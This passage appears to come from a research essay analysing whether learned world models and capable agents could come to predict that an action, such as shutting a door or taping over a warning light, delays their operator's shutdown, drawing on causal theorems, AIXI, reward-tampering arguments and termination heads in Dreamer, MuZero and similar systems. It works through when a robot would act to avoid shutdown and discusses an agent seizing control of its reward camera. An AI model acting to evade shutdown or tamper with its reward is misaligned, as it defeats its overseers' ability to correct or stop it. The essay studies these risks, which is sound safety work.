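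The remaining possibility is that the model has never seen anyone shut a door on the operator but knows the parts of what would happen. In other rooms, it has seen closed doors stop people four times in five. In its own room, with the door open, it has seen the operator arrive with probability 0.1 per step and switch it off each time. If both mechanisms carry over unchanged, then

P(end | do(door shut)) = P(operator tries to enter) × P(gets in | door shut) × P(end | gets in)

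= 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02.

This is the hazard in M1, the model in which the operator has to walk in. The robot learned of it without having to shut the door.

Yi and colleagues prove a similar result. If two interventions change different mechanisms and leave all others unchanged, their effects on the log probabilities add up, so data on each intervention separately determine the effect of both together. Here, shutting the door changes whether a visitor gets in, and having the operator as the visitor changes what happens next. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover the door, because it requires every state possible under one condition to be possible under the others, and a visitor can be kept out only when the door is shut. For the same reason, the factor formula would divide zero by zero. The calculation above avoids this problem by following the order of events, taking the chance of getting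 in from rooms with shut doors and the chance of shutdown after entry from the operator's visits.

Several things must hold for 0.02 to be the right answer and for the model to reach it:

1. The model represents the door and the operator as such. It treats this door as the same kind of object as those in other rooms, and the operator as someone who has to come through it.
2. The operator tries to enter as often when the door is shut as when it is open.
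3. A shut door stops the operator as often as it stopped other people.
4. Shutdown happens only through the operator's arrival, and the model has learned this.

Conditions 2 and 3 are forms of modularity, the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Saengkyongam and Silva describe modularity as a basic property of structural causal models. Jakobsen points out that even interpreting a fitted line causally in the ordinary way assumes that the mechanism doesn't change when someone sets its input artificially. The robot's records with the door open can't show whether either condition holds.

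Each condition can fail separately. If the model stores only the chance that the run ends and doesn't represent the operator, it can't apply the factor of 0.2 and will forecast 0.1 for a shut door. If a shut door worries the operator into trying five times as often, the hazard is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so shutting the door doesn't lower it. If the people stopped by doors in other rooms had no keys but the operator has one, the hazard is again 0.1. In the last two cases the model would still forecast 0.02, and the robot would waste 1 on shutting the door.

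Condition 4 can be partly true. Let λ be the share of shutdowns that come through the door, while the rest come by remote switch. The hazard with the door shut is then

0.1 × (1 − 0.8λ).

With λ = 0.5, the hazard is 0.06, and shutting the door yields 16.7 − 1 = 15.7. Shutting the door is worthwhile at any hazard below 1/11, which corresponds to λ above about 0.114. So a model could wrongly assign most shutdowns to a remote switch and still lead the robot to shut the door.

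How well this reasoning applies depends on the kind of training. It applies best to an untried lever, provided the data include shut doors elsewhere. For an absent lever, the model needs another way to estimate the 0.2. It may have learned that walls block the robot, but it must also infer that a door can act as a wall and that what blocks a robot blocks a person. For an observed lever, the model may be able to estimate the 0.2 directly from other robots' runs, and condition 3 is more plausible if the visitors those robots shut out were also operators.

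The disconnected lever is the most troublesome case for a developer. A model that combines mechanisms this way can attribute the unchanged hazard of 0.1 to the other entrance in the training room. In a room without that entrance, it would predict a hazard of 0.02, no matter how often it had shut the door without effect. Whether trained networks combine mechanisms like this is an empirical question.

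### When a timer ended the training runs

Condition 4 fails completely if software ended the training runs. Suppose a program stopped each run at random, with probability 0.1 after every step. Cleaners and engineers still came and went, so the model could learn that shut doors stop people four times in five. But a run was no more likely to end when someone came in than when nobody did. Because the data contain no physical route to shutdown, an accurate model would predict a 0.1 chance of shutdown at each step with or without visitors, and therefore with the door open or shut.

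The model has good evidence that the action has no effect, as it would for a disconnected lever, but its forecast will be wrong in deployment if a human operator has to walk in to switch the robot off.

The error may be short-lived if the model continues to learn from deployment. One explanation of the new records is that the operator's arrival ends the run. Another is that a timer still ends runs with probability 0.1 at each step, and the operator happens to walk in on a tenth of steps. An ending that coincides with an arrival is 10 times as likely under the first explanation, and each step with neither an arrival nor an ending is 1/0.9 times as likely. A ten-step run that ends as the operator arrives therefore favours the first explanation by 10 × (1/0.9)⁹, or about 26 to 1, and two such runs favour it by more than 600 to 1. The model can learn that arrivals end runs without the robot touching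 the door, then combine this with what it knows about doors to forecast 0.02.

A timer may not keep the link between the operator's arrival and shutdown out of training either. If the simulator shows an operator appearing beside the robot whenever the timer fires, every shutdown in the data coincides with an arrival. The model could then represent the arrival as the cause of shutdown and predict that shutting the door would delay it, although the door has no effect in that simulator.

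## What theorems about ideal and capable agents imply

We can also use an agent's performance, rather than its training data, to work out what it must have learned. If a robot decides well whenever the best choice depends on how a shut door affects the operator, it must be able to predict that effect accurately, however it learned to. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems of this kind. Researchers have also studied how idealised agents would estimate their own chance of dying and investigate the source of their reward.

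### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility. The environment consists of finitely many variables, some of which cause others. A shift is an intervention on these variables, such as fixing a door shut. The agent knows which shift has happened and must choose well without retraining. They prove that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's optimal choices under all mixtures of shifts determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. By contrast, the causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

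The proof works by offering the agent different mixtures of shifts and finding the ones at which its best choice changes. For example, suppose backing up its work before a step lowers the robot's reward by 0.05, and ending the run without a backup lowers it by 1. Backing up doesn't affect when the run ends, and it is worthwhile if the hazard is above 0.05. Suppose also that someone else shuts the door with probability p, and the robot knows p but can't see the door. If the door works (M1), the hazard is 0.1 − 0.08p, so an optimal robot stops backing up once p exceeds 0.625. If the operator has a remote switch (M0), the robot always backs up. An observer who sees the robot's choice change at 0.625 can calculate that the hazard behind a shut door is 0.02.

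Even if the agent is not optimal, the observer can recover an approximate model as long as the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the backup example, a robot with δ = 0.01 may change its choice when the hazard is anywhere within 0.01 of 0.05. A change at p = 0.625 then shows only that the hazard behind a shut door is between 0.004 and 0.036. The recovered graph may also be missing weak causal links.

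Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. So a robot that learned about shut doors in order to time its backups could use the same knowledge to work out that shutting the door would prolong its run. Its actions in the backup task had no effect on when a run ended, but the task rewarded it for accurately forecasting the end when the door was shut. Reward can therefore teach an agent how to delay shutdown even if the agent can't influence termination during training. To prevent that, a developer would also have to leave out tasks in which the best choice depends on when the run will end.

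The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision has no effect on the environment, which is true of backing up but not of shutting the door. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other tasks, because this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem's guarantee also covers only variables that affect the utility. If the best choice in training never depended on when a run would end, good performance there is no evidence that the agent can predict when a run will end. Finally, Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, even if it would need that model to generalise. The records of an open door don't identify such a model.

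### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows the agent's actions to change the environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the transition probabilities stay fixed, and the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

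Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate improves as the agent gets more reliable or can achieve deeper goals. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible sub-goals, and its action indicates which one is more likely to succeed. For example, before trying an action many times, the robot could choose between the goal of getting a certain result at most k times and the goal of getting it more than k times. The value of k at which the robot changes its choice, divided by the number of tries, is close to the probability of that result.

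Permanent shutdown violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, since no action leads out of it. Treating the start of the next run as the state that follows shutdown restores the assumption, but the goals must then extend over several runs. Suppose the robot is competent at such goals and the true hazard behind the shut door is 0.02. With δ = 0 and n = 9, the error is at most 0.07, so the estimate is at most 0.09, which is below 1/11, the hazard below which shutting the door is worthwhile. With δ = 0.5, the same accuracy requires n = 17. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true hazard were 0.001, even a perfect agent with n = 101 could have an error of about 0.0045, over four times the hazard. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one limited to goals of finite depth, may not need to learn some low-probability transitions.

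The theorem sets a demanding standard of competence, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy rather than the best one tried in training. Suppose a job takes 30 steps. With the door open, the robot finishes it with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. Shutting the door, if it works, raises this to 0.98²⁹, or about 0.557. A robot that leaves the door open therefore achieves under 9% of the best possible success rate if the door works, but is optimal if it doesn't. The developer sees a 4.7% success rate either way, and can't tell from it whether the robot is competent in the theorem's sense.

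Many training goals don't depend on the door even in this way. For example, the developer might score only how well the robot sorts parts while it is running. Robots that believe M0 and robots that believe M1 can then be equally good at every training goal, so their competence is no evidence about which forecast they hold. The proof requires competence at only a small set of n goals, but success at those goals has to depend on the probability in question.

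The experiments used environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of a random policy. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. But a random policy tries all the actions, so the training data covered them, which isn't true in the example of the untried door.

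Some agents need no world model. Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if it pursues only goals that its first action must achieve. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability, because they can construct a policy that is optimal whatever the probability is. A robot that looks only one step ahead can therefore act optimally without knowing what a shut door does. It may still have learned this if it has a separate world model, because that model is trained whether or not the planner needs the result.

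Richens and colleagues also note that even optimal performance on every goal leaves some causal relations unidentified. When one variable causes another within the same step, almost any transition probabilities are compatible with either causal direction. For example, if an operator appears whenever a run ends, the robot could be optimal without knowing whether the arrival or a timer ends it. This doesn't matter if the training room has a door, because the chance of shutdown at each step after the door is shut is itself one of the transition probabilities. But a robot that first encounters a door in deployment needs to know whether arrivals cause shutdown, and competence in a doorless room doesn't ensure that it knows this.

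The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. An agent can also have a better model than its behaviour reveals, for instance if it plans badly.

A variant of the theorem may be more useful to a developer. It assumes that the agent has a world model and acts nearly optimally according to that model. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, whether or not that model is accurate. A developer could in principle use the procedure to find out what effect the robot expects a shut door to have, by giving the robot choices between goals that depend on that effect.

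### An agent that never observes its own death

An agent's estimate of its risk of shutdown may change as it keeps running, whatever it learned in training. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this in AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment and initially gives simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In some of these environments, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no action.

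Suppose the true environment is risky, and compare it with a safe version in which the risk of death is zero and the other probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1. Each time the agent survives a step with risk of death L, the odds in favour of the safe version rise by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Only death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't update on its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds never move towards the risky version, and that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true chance is.

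The robot would show the same effect if it learned from a single life. Suppose it starts with even odds between a hazard of 0.1 and a hazard of zero. If it survives 50 steps, the odds become (1/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194 to 1, in favour of zero, and its forecast hazard falls from 0.05 to about 0.0005. If the true hazard is 0.1, only about 1 robot in 194 lasts that long, but those that do are wrongly confident that the hazard is zero. Such a robot would see little point in a lever. Even if it were sure that the door stopped four visits in five, it would expect shutting the door to add only about 0.11 steps over the next 50, and it would give up 1 to do it.

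This result concerns only the sequence of actions the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. AIXI never jumps. Staying put has the same outcome whether or not the jump is fatal, so surviving there gives AIXI no evidence about the cliff, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it. AIXI therefore learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it would survive every possible action.

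A robot that has survived with the door open becomes more confident that an open door is safe and loses interest in shutting it. A robot that has always kept the door shut gets no evidence about whether an open door is safe. If it started out believing that an open door is dangerous, it will still believe this after any number of steps, and so will have a reason to keep the door shut.

Training over many runs is different, because the model persists after each run and learns from how that run ended. The hypothesis that runs never end gives every recorded ending a probability of zero, so a single ending refutes it, and the robot's training data contain 1,000. If the robot then survives 500 steps in deployment and gives them the same weight as the 10,000 steps in training, its estimate of the chance that a run ends at a given step falls only from 0.1 to 1,000/10,500, or about 0.095.

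The selection effect can return in two ways. The training software might leave out the last step of each run, so that the training data include only steps after which the run continued. Or the robot might conclude that deployment differs from training and estimate the new hazard from its own deployment alone, where it has observed only survival. Pooling records from many deployed robots would avoid the second problem, because the records would include runs that ended.

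Martin and colleagues also show that the value of delaying death depends on the sign of the reward, because death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. If the robot received −1 per step instead of 1, its expected total would be −10 with the door open and −50 − 1 = −51 with a working door shut. The forecast that shutting the door delays shutdown would then be a reason to leave it open, and the robot would have an incentive to find levers that hasten shutdown. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might make an agent destroy itself once it became dangerously capable, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

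### Testing rival explanations of reward

AIXI learns about risk only from the actions it happens to take. A capable agent might instead choose an action to learn its effects. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a similar argument about reward in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. If a developer gives an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the developer. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent an incentive to interfere with how it receives reward.

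Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. All the agent's past data fit both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, the way to maximise reward is to control what the camera reads and prevent anyone from interfering.

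The argument depends on these assumptions, among others:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't consider the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. It has some way of gaining lasting control over what the camera sees.

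Cohen gives cases where some of these assumptions fail. For an agent that only plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game, so the agent wouldn't spend effort testing the alternative. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless developers make a special effort to avoid this.

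One interviewer suggests showing the agent during training that tampered rewards don't count, by sometimes putting paper in front of the camera. Cohen replies that the developer would need some signal to mark these cases, such as a button. The camera hypothesis could then become "my reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which also fits the new data. He concedes that such measures might make the camera hypothesis so complex that the agent no longer considers it, and would like people to investigate this.

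The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises the more general objection that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming what the agent pursues. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might prefer the pizza to a reward that came without it. Such an agent would have no motive to control the camera. But a later note in the essay limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a world model. An agent that chooses actions by adding up the reward its model predicts does pursue predicted reward.

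### The parallel for shutdown

Cohen and colleagues' argument is about reward, but a similar argument could be made about termination. M0 and M1 are rival explanations of why runs end, just as the box and the camera are rival explanations of reward, and both fit the records of an open door. An agent that considered both could test which was right by shutting the door. It would have a reason to do this even if it had never tried it and did not yet believe it would work, as long as M1 seemed likely enough to make the test worthwhile.

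The parallel is imperfect. The experiment with the paper always favours the camera hypothesis, because the reward does reach the agent through the camera. Shutting the door could favour either model, and a robot whose operator has a remote switch might learn that the door is useless. A test whose bad outcome is shutdown is also harder to learn from. As with the disconnected door, a long run favours M1 even if the robot survived by luck. Evidence against M1 arrives only when the robot is switched off, and the robot can learn from it only if its records carry over to a later run.

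Each of the first four assumptions has a counterpart here. The third is doubtful for an agent trained in a simple simulator where a timer ends every run. Like the chess player, that agent would need a far more complicated hypothesis to connect the end of a run with a person at a door. An agent that already models people and buildings in detail could add that hypothesis with little added complexity. The fourth holds for the robot, which loses 1 by running its test, but it might not hold if the operator punished attempts to shut the door.

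The developer's countermeasure, training with a disconnected door, resembles blocking the camera and pressing the button. It also leaves the agent with a hypothesis that fits the new data, which is that shut doors delay shutdown in rooms with no other entrance. The agent could test this when it reaches such a room.

The assumption that the agent considers rival hypotheses may be the one least likely to hold for current world models. AIXI keeps every hypothesis that its data haven't refuted. A single trained network gives only one forecast for the shut door, so a planner that relies on it has no rival forecasts to test. If the developer trains several networks on the same data and gives the planner all their forecasts, the forecasts may disagree about the shut door. A planner that seeks out such disagreement would then have a reason to try the door.

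## Experiments on how learned models predict the end of an episode

World models handle the end of an episode in several ways, and some designs leave the model unable to predict that a shut door would affect when the episode ends.

### Models with a termination head

The Dreamer agents train inside their own world models, so they need to predict when an imagined episode would end. The second version, from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), has an output that estimates the probability of an episode ending. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that without such an output, the agent tries to collect reward in imagined states it could never reach, because the episode would already be over.

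Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its model keeps a running summary of the past, h, and updates it at each step:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))

Here z is a compressed code for the observation and a is the action. From h(t) and z(t) the model predicts the reward r(t) and a continuation flag c(t), which is 1 if the run goes on and 0 if it ends. Recorded flags train this output by logistic regression. Leaving aside a term that blends in estimated values, the agent maximises

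R(t) = r(t) + γ c(t) R(t+1), with γ = 0.997.

The continuation output does not take the action as a direct input. To predict that shutting the door delays shutdown, the model must therefore encode the action in h, retain that information for as long as the door stays shut, and use it to change c. If all of this works and the predicted hazard is 0.02, the discounted total is 43.6 − 1 = 42.6 with the door shut, compared with 9.7 with it open.

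DreamerV3 chooses actions with a separate network, the actor, instead of planning at each step. The actor learns from imagined runs of 16 steps that start from recorded situations. This leaves another gap in the no-gradient argument, because the actor's gradient comes from imagined runs, where an action can change the chance of reaching a later step even though no action did so in the real runs. If the actor samples "shut the door" in imagination and the model forecasts a 0.02 chance that the episode ends, training reinforces an action that the robot has never performed.

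In that case, the actor would soon shut the real door, because DreamerV3 trains its networks while it interacts with the environment. The model would then train on the result. A way to delay shutdown is therefore more likely to remain untried throughout training if the model doesn't predict any benefit from it, or if the actor didn't collect the training data.

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) adds a termination head to an agent that does plan. It extends TD-MPC2, which chooses actions by simulating candidate sequences in a learned model and originally had no termination output. The new head reads both the latent state (the model's internal code for the situation) and the candidate action. Its training loss is

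L = L(TD-MPC2) + α CE(δ̂, δ),

where δ records whether the run ended at that step, δ̂ is the predicted probability, α is a fixed weight, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Training also cuts off the value targets at terminal states. A planner can't do the same, because it has only noisy predictions of when a run will end. It therefore truncates softly, giving later rewards less weight as the predicted probability of termination accumulates.

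In that work, a simulated humanoid's episode ended after 500 steps or when any part of its body except its feet touched the floor, so the head had many examples of actions that led to a fall. In a robot, such a head could link shutting the door to a lower hazard at the step when the robot shuts it. At every later step the robot is doing ordinary work, so the latent state would have to record that the door is shut for the predicted hazard to stay lower.

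*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) freezes the rest of the model before training the head that predicts endings. If the frozen features don't distinguish an open door from a shut one, the head can't either. Because endings are rare in the paper's Atari games, training weights each one 1,000 times as heavily as a step after which the game continues, and a later calibration corrects the inflated probabilities. Among other conditions for use, two measures of the head's error must be no more than 1.25 times those of a constant forecast at the average rate. For the robot, a head that always outputs 0.1 would meet this error limit. It would be as accurate as possible on the open-door records, but it would predict the same chance of an ending whether the door was open or shut.

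### Models that express an ending through reward

MuZero has no output that predicts whether an episode has ended. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only the reward, the value of a situation and the moves its search would favour. Training treats terminal states as absorbing, meaning that nothing changes after the end, and the search can continue past that point. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined states past the end of the game in Gomoku, a board game. A decoder that turned the model's internal states back into boards produced blurry images for these states, but the value estimates stayed accurate as long as the search hadn't gone too far past the end.

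A lever can still have an effect in this design, through predicted reward. With absorbing endings, the average reward at the k-th step is 0.9^(k−1) with the door open and 0.98^(k−1) with a working door shut. Schrittwieser and colleagues unrolled the model for five steps in training. Over five steps, the rewards sum to 4.10 with the door open and 4.80 with it shut. The difference of about 0.71 is less than the penalty of 1 for shutting the door, so the robot would shut it only if the search went deeper or the value estimate made up the shortfall.

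A developer would find this forecast hard to detect because no single output gives the model's predicted probability of shutdown. A longer run and a more productive one both appear as more reward, and MuZero's internal states need not correspond to real situations.

### Endings that the model does not count

*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* counts an Atari game as terminated when the game is over, but not when the experimenter cuts it off. Suppose a developer applied the same rule to the robot and recorded every shutdown as a cut-off. The head would be trained on 10,000 steps with no terminations, and could learn to predict a hazard of zero. With a discount of 0.997, the robot's predicted return would be about 333 with the door open and 332 with it shut, so it would leave the door open.

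This design can't represent a way to delay shutdown, because it always predicts that the run will never end. It relies on the false belief that shutdown is impossible, and Thornley and colleagues warned that an agent might come to recognise that the belief is false. The model could also represent shutdown indirectly, through reward. If the logs continued after the robot was switched off and recorded zero reward at each step, the model could learn that the operator's visits lead to a long stretch without reward.

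### An outside observer who ends the run

The robot's operator resembles the observer studied by Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*. Their Termination Markov Decision Process describes an agent that someone else can stop, such as a self-driving car whose passenger takes over when uncomfortable. The observer has a private cost for each action in each situation. At step h, the probability that the run ends is

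ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The costs add up over the run, and b sets the hazard when they are all zero.

The agent never observes the costs, so it estimates them by finding the values that make the recorded endings, and the recorded steps without an ending, most probable. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated cost shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has taken that action in that situation. The costs are harder to estimate when termination is very likely or very unlikely, because an extra cost then barely changes the probability of termination.

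The robot fits this framework. With b = ln 9, the hazard is 0.1. Shutting a working door has a cost of about −1.69, which stays in the sum and keeps the hazard at 0.02 for the rest of the run. The framework allows negative costs, which it treats as good behaviour that makes up for earlier mistakes. But it doesn't distinguish an action that satisfies the observer from one that keeps the observer out.

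If the robot has never shut the door, the records don't depend on the door's cost. The learner also penalises large costs, so its estimate for the door is exactly zero, which gives the same forecast as M0, where the operator has a remote switch. Before planning, the learner subtracts a bonus from this estimate. The bonus is largest for rarely tried actions, so the learner treats an untried action as less likely to end the run. Shutting the door is worthwhile if its cost is below −ln(10/9), or about −0.105, so even a modest bonus leads the robot to try it.

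Tennenholtz and colleagues' neural-network version trains several cost networks and uses the lowest estimate. In driving and simplified Atari games, it did better than methods that simply penalised termination. If the networks gave different estimates for a shut door, this version would use the one most favourable to shutting it.

### How many endings a language-based model foresaw

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a world model correctly predicted the end of an episode. Their agent worked in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science tasks. The agent and the world model were separate adaptations of the same 4-billion-parameter language model. The world model received the task, the recent actions, the current observation and a candidate action. It then wrote out the next observation, adding a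 marker if it predicted that the simulator would end the task.

In three runs, the world model kept learning from the agent's latest experience. It predicted 73 to 75% of the steps that ended an episode, and it predicted 84 to 86% of all observations exactly. In one further run, the researchers kept the world model in its initial state. It predicted 49 to 52% of endings, and the share of observations it predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68% as the agent reached situations unlike those in the model's training data.

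Those percentages count only endings that happened, so a model that often predicted endings that didn't happen could score just as well. Another measurement suggests that predicted endings were usually informative. Gao and colleagues played out pairs of actions from the same situation. Late in training, when the model predicted that one of the two actions would end the episode and their real outcomes differed, it ranked them correctly about 95% of the time.

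The count of missed endings may include episodes that were cut off at the 40-step limit. The world model couldn't have predicted those cut-offs, because its input, unlike the agent's, had no step counter. In the final evaluation, the full version of the agent reached the limit in 16.8% of its episodes.

Many of these endings depended on what the agent did. Focusing on the wrong object ended a task in failure, so the training data contained many cases in which one action ended an episode and another didn't. The forecasts also seem to have affected behaviour. On tasks with several stages, the agent with the fixed world model ended 62.6% of its episodes late in training by focusing on the wrong object, compared with 32.5% for the agent with the updated model. The 62.6% figure comes from a single run.

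A language-based model can learn which actions end an episode when its training data contain many such actions. This is weak evidence about uninfluenceable termination, where the data contain none. This kind of model would also handle the robot's hazard badly. Gao and colleagues used the model's most probable prediction, and at a hazard of 0.1 or 0.02 the most probable outcome is that the run continues. The model would predict no shutdowns, so its written prediction wouldn't show that a working door had any effect on them.

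The effect could still arise through the critic, a network that estimates the agent's chance of success from the predicted observation. If the critic had learned to assign higher values to situations with a shut door, the agent would learn to prefer them. As in DreamerV3, training also uses forecasts about actions the agent did not take. At each step the agent samples four candidate actions and executes one, but the world model and critic evaluate every distinct candidate. In deployment the agent acts without the world model or critic, but it keeps any preferences it learned from their forecasts.

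### Causal confusion

A termination head may predict every recorded ending correctly and still have learned the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the same error in systems that learn to copy an expert. In its example, two networks learn to drive from video of a human driver. One gets video that shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same video with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recorded driving well, but the first learns to brake only when the light is on, and drives badly.

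To produce the error in experiments, de Haan and colleagues gave some networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. They did this in MountainCar, in which a car must climb a hill, in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and in three Atari games, where they printed the action on the screen as a small symbol. All the networks had near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to act as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions more accurately but scored worse in play.

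De Haan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another team's experiment with a realistic driving game. Giving the network the car's past positions reduced its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834 on recorded driving. But when the network drove in the game, its distance fell from 269 to 145 and its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though the number of collisions varied widely.

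More recent work finds related errors in other kinds of model. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports on a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. The white background caused its failures, but a method that trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones appeared to attribute them to a book stacked on top, which was also present when the robot failed. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language agents that learned to search the web for factual questions and run code for mathematics. In training, the factual questions came with a particular pair of tags. When the researchers added those tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

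Ordinary accuracy tests don't reliably reveal such errors. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) notes that a common score for driving systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, changes little even when researchers remove the camera input.

### Elapsed time and warning lights

When nothing the robot does can affect when a training episode ends, the head has no examples of actions that delay the end, but other things may still predict it. If a timer stopped every training run after exactly ten steps, elapsed time would predict every ending. A model that counts the steps in its internal state would forecast an end at step ten whether the door was open or shut, so it would give the robot no reason to touch the door. But a model that reads the time from a clock on the wall may forecast that stopping the clock prevents shutdown.

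The robot's operator gives no such cue, because the hazard is 0.1 at every step. But suppose the operator decides at the start of a step whether to switch the robot off at the end of that step, and a warning light comes on as soon as the operator decides to do so. The decision causes both the light and the shutdown, without the light causing the shutdown. Similarly, a danger on the road makes a driver brake, which turns on the brake light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses this common-cause structure to explain causal confusion as a case of confounding.

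The 10,000 training steps then look like this:

| What the camera shows | Steps in training | Steps that ended the run | Forecast of a head that relies on the light | True hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light off | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light on | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Light covered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Training strongly favours a head that reads the light. Without the light, the best possible forecast is a 0.1 probability of shutdown at every step, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.325 per step. A head that reads the light can reduce this loss to zero, and then there is no error left to train it on anything else about shutdown.

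Suppose that the robot can cover the light with tape, which reduces its reward by 1. It has never covered this light, but it has covered other things and can predict that the light will no longer be visible. If the head predicts an ending only when the light is visibly on, it will predict no shutdown once the light is covered. With a discount of 0.997, the planner's predicted return is about 332 for covering the light and less than 10 for leaving it alone, so the robot covers it. Covering the light is a false lever, because the operator still comes as often as before and the robot has only lost 1 unit of reward.

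The door can become a false lever in the same way if the operator shuts the robot down with a remote switch but always does so from the corridor, where the robot can see him through the open door. A head that relies on the operator being visible may predict that the robot won't be shut down once the closed door hides him, even though the switch would still work.

This outcome isn't certain, because a covered light looks different from one that is off, and a head trained without examples of tape might give any forecast for it. The experiments on causal confusion above also tested policies and failure classifiers rather than termination heads. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) comes closer, since it describes the same problem in world models. In its example, a green light always accompanies another agent's intention to move, so the model can't identify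 which of the two makes the agent go.

### Training a false lever away

De Haan and colleagues address this problem by intervening. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. Each subset represents a hypothesis about which inputs cause the expert's actions, so n inputs give 2ⁿ hypotheses. They then look for the right one by asking the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagree, or by acting on different hypotheses and comparing the rewards.

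For the robot, a head that uses the light and a head that ignores it make different predictions when the light is covered. The developer can have the robot cover the light in some training runs. The operator will switch the robot off as often as before, and a single shutdown with the light covered contradicts the first head's forecast of zero chance of shutdown. Unlike tests of a working door, these runs give the robot no influence over termination, because the light never affected whether the robot was switched off.

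A few such runs may not change the head quickly. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that learn from fixed records containing only rare counterexamples. In its traffic simulation, a tile in the corner of the screen turned yellow whenever the vehicle in front had stopped. Obeying the tile was the best policy for 98% of the data, but failed when the agent was first in line at a red light. An agent trained on randomly chosen records that showed the tile needed four times as many training steps to perform as well as one trained on records without it.

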